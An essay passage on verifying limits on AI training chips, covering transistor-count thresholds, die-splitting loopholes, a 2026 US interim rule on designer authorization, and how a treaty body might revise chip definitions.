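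A line of 30 billion transistors is workable for many products. Apple's A17 Pro has 19 billion and Nvidia's A100 has 54 billion. But the line misclassifies some chips. Apple's M3 Max, a laptop chip, is over it, while Nvidia's V100, on which OpenAI trained GPT-3, has only 21 billion. American officials could accept leaving out the V100, because its total performance is also below their threshold, but the omission would be unacceptable to negotiators who wanted to stop all new training chips.

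The test suits inspectors because nobody has to study the circuit. The rule allows an approximate transistor count, found by multiplying the process's transistor density by the die's area. At the H100's average density, 30 billion transistors take up about 305 square millimetres, roughly three times the area of a phone processor. An inspector with a list of nodes and a way of measuring dies could apply the test on the factory floor.

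However, the count covers everything in the finished package, while a fab inspector sees individual dies. If a designer split an accelerator into several dies of 150 square millimetres, each would fall well under the limit. Inspectors would have to follow the dies to the packaging plant or set a lower limit at the fab, which would catch more chips that the limit isn't meant to cover.

The American rule now depends less on the chip and more on who designed it. An interim rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 removes two of the ways to overcome the presumption for designers based in, or owned from, China and other countries on several American control lists, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The interim rule does the same for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. For these designers, a low transistor count is generally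 no longer enough, and the department must have approved or authorized the company.

Foundries now also need a licence to supply certain data-centre chips anywhere in the world if the designer is neither authorized nor approved. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) points out that this immediately affects Israeli designers, who can't qualify as authorized and so avoid disruption only if they have already been approved. The rule is open for comment until January 2027, so the details may change.

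The shift is plausibly because a government can vet a company more easily than it can check every claim about a chip. That reasoning doesn't apply to an agreement between rival states. The rule targets customers who deceive a foundry, and it relies on the foundry or the packaging company to tell the truth. In a secret switch, the state may control the designer, the fab and the packaging plant. All three would attest to whatever it wanted, so inspectors would have to measure the chips themselves.

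The presumption is still worth adopting because it also covers future designs. A treaty could treat every design above a certain die size or transistor count as prohibited until the operator showed that it was allowed. The operator would register a new product before ordering its reticles, and inspectors would use the weeks of mask-making to decide whether it belonged on the declared line. Most phone processors would be small enough to pass without inspectors examining their designs.

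Someone would still have to rule on doubtful cases and revise the limits as chips improved. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, a technical body proposes changes to the definitions, and the United States and China can each veto them. The body's director may make urgent changes for thirty days without waiting for approval, but only to the limits on training, computer clusters and research, not to the definition of an AI chip. If a new kind of accelerator fell just outside that definition, either government could veto a change to include it, and inspectors who found it on a wafer would have no violation to report.
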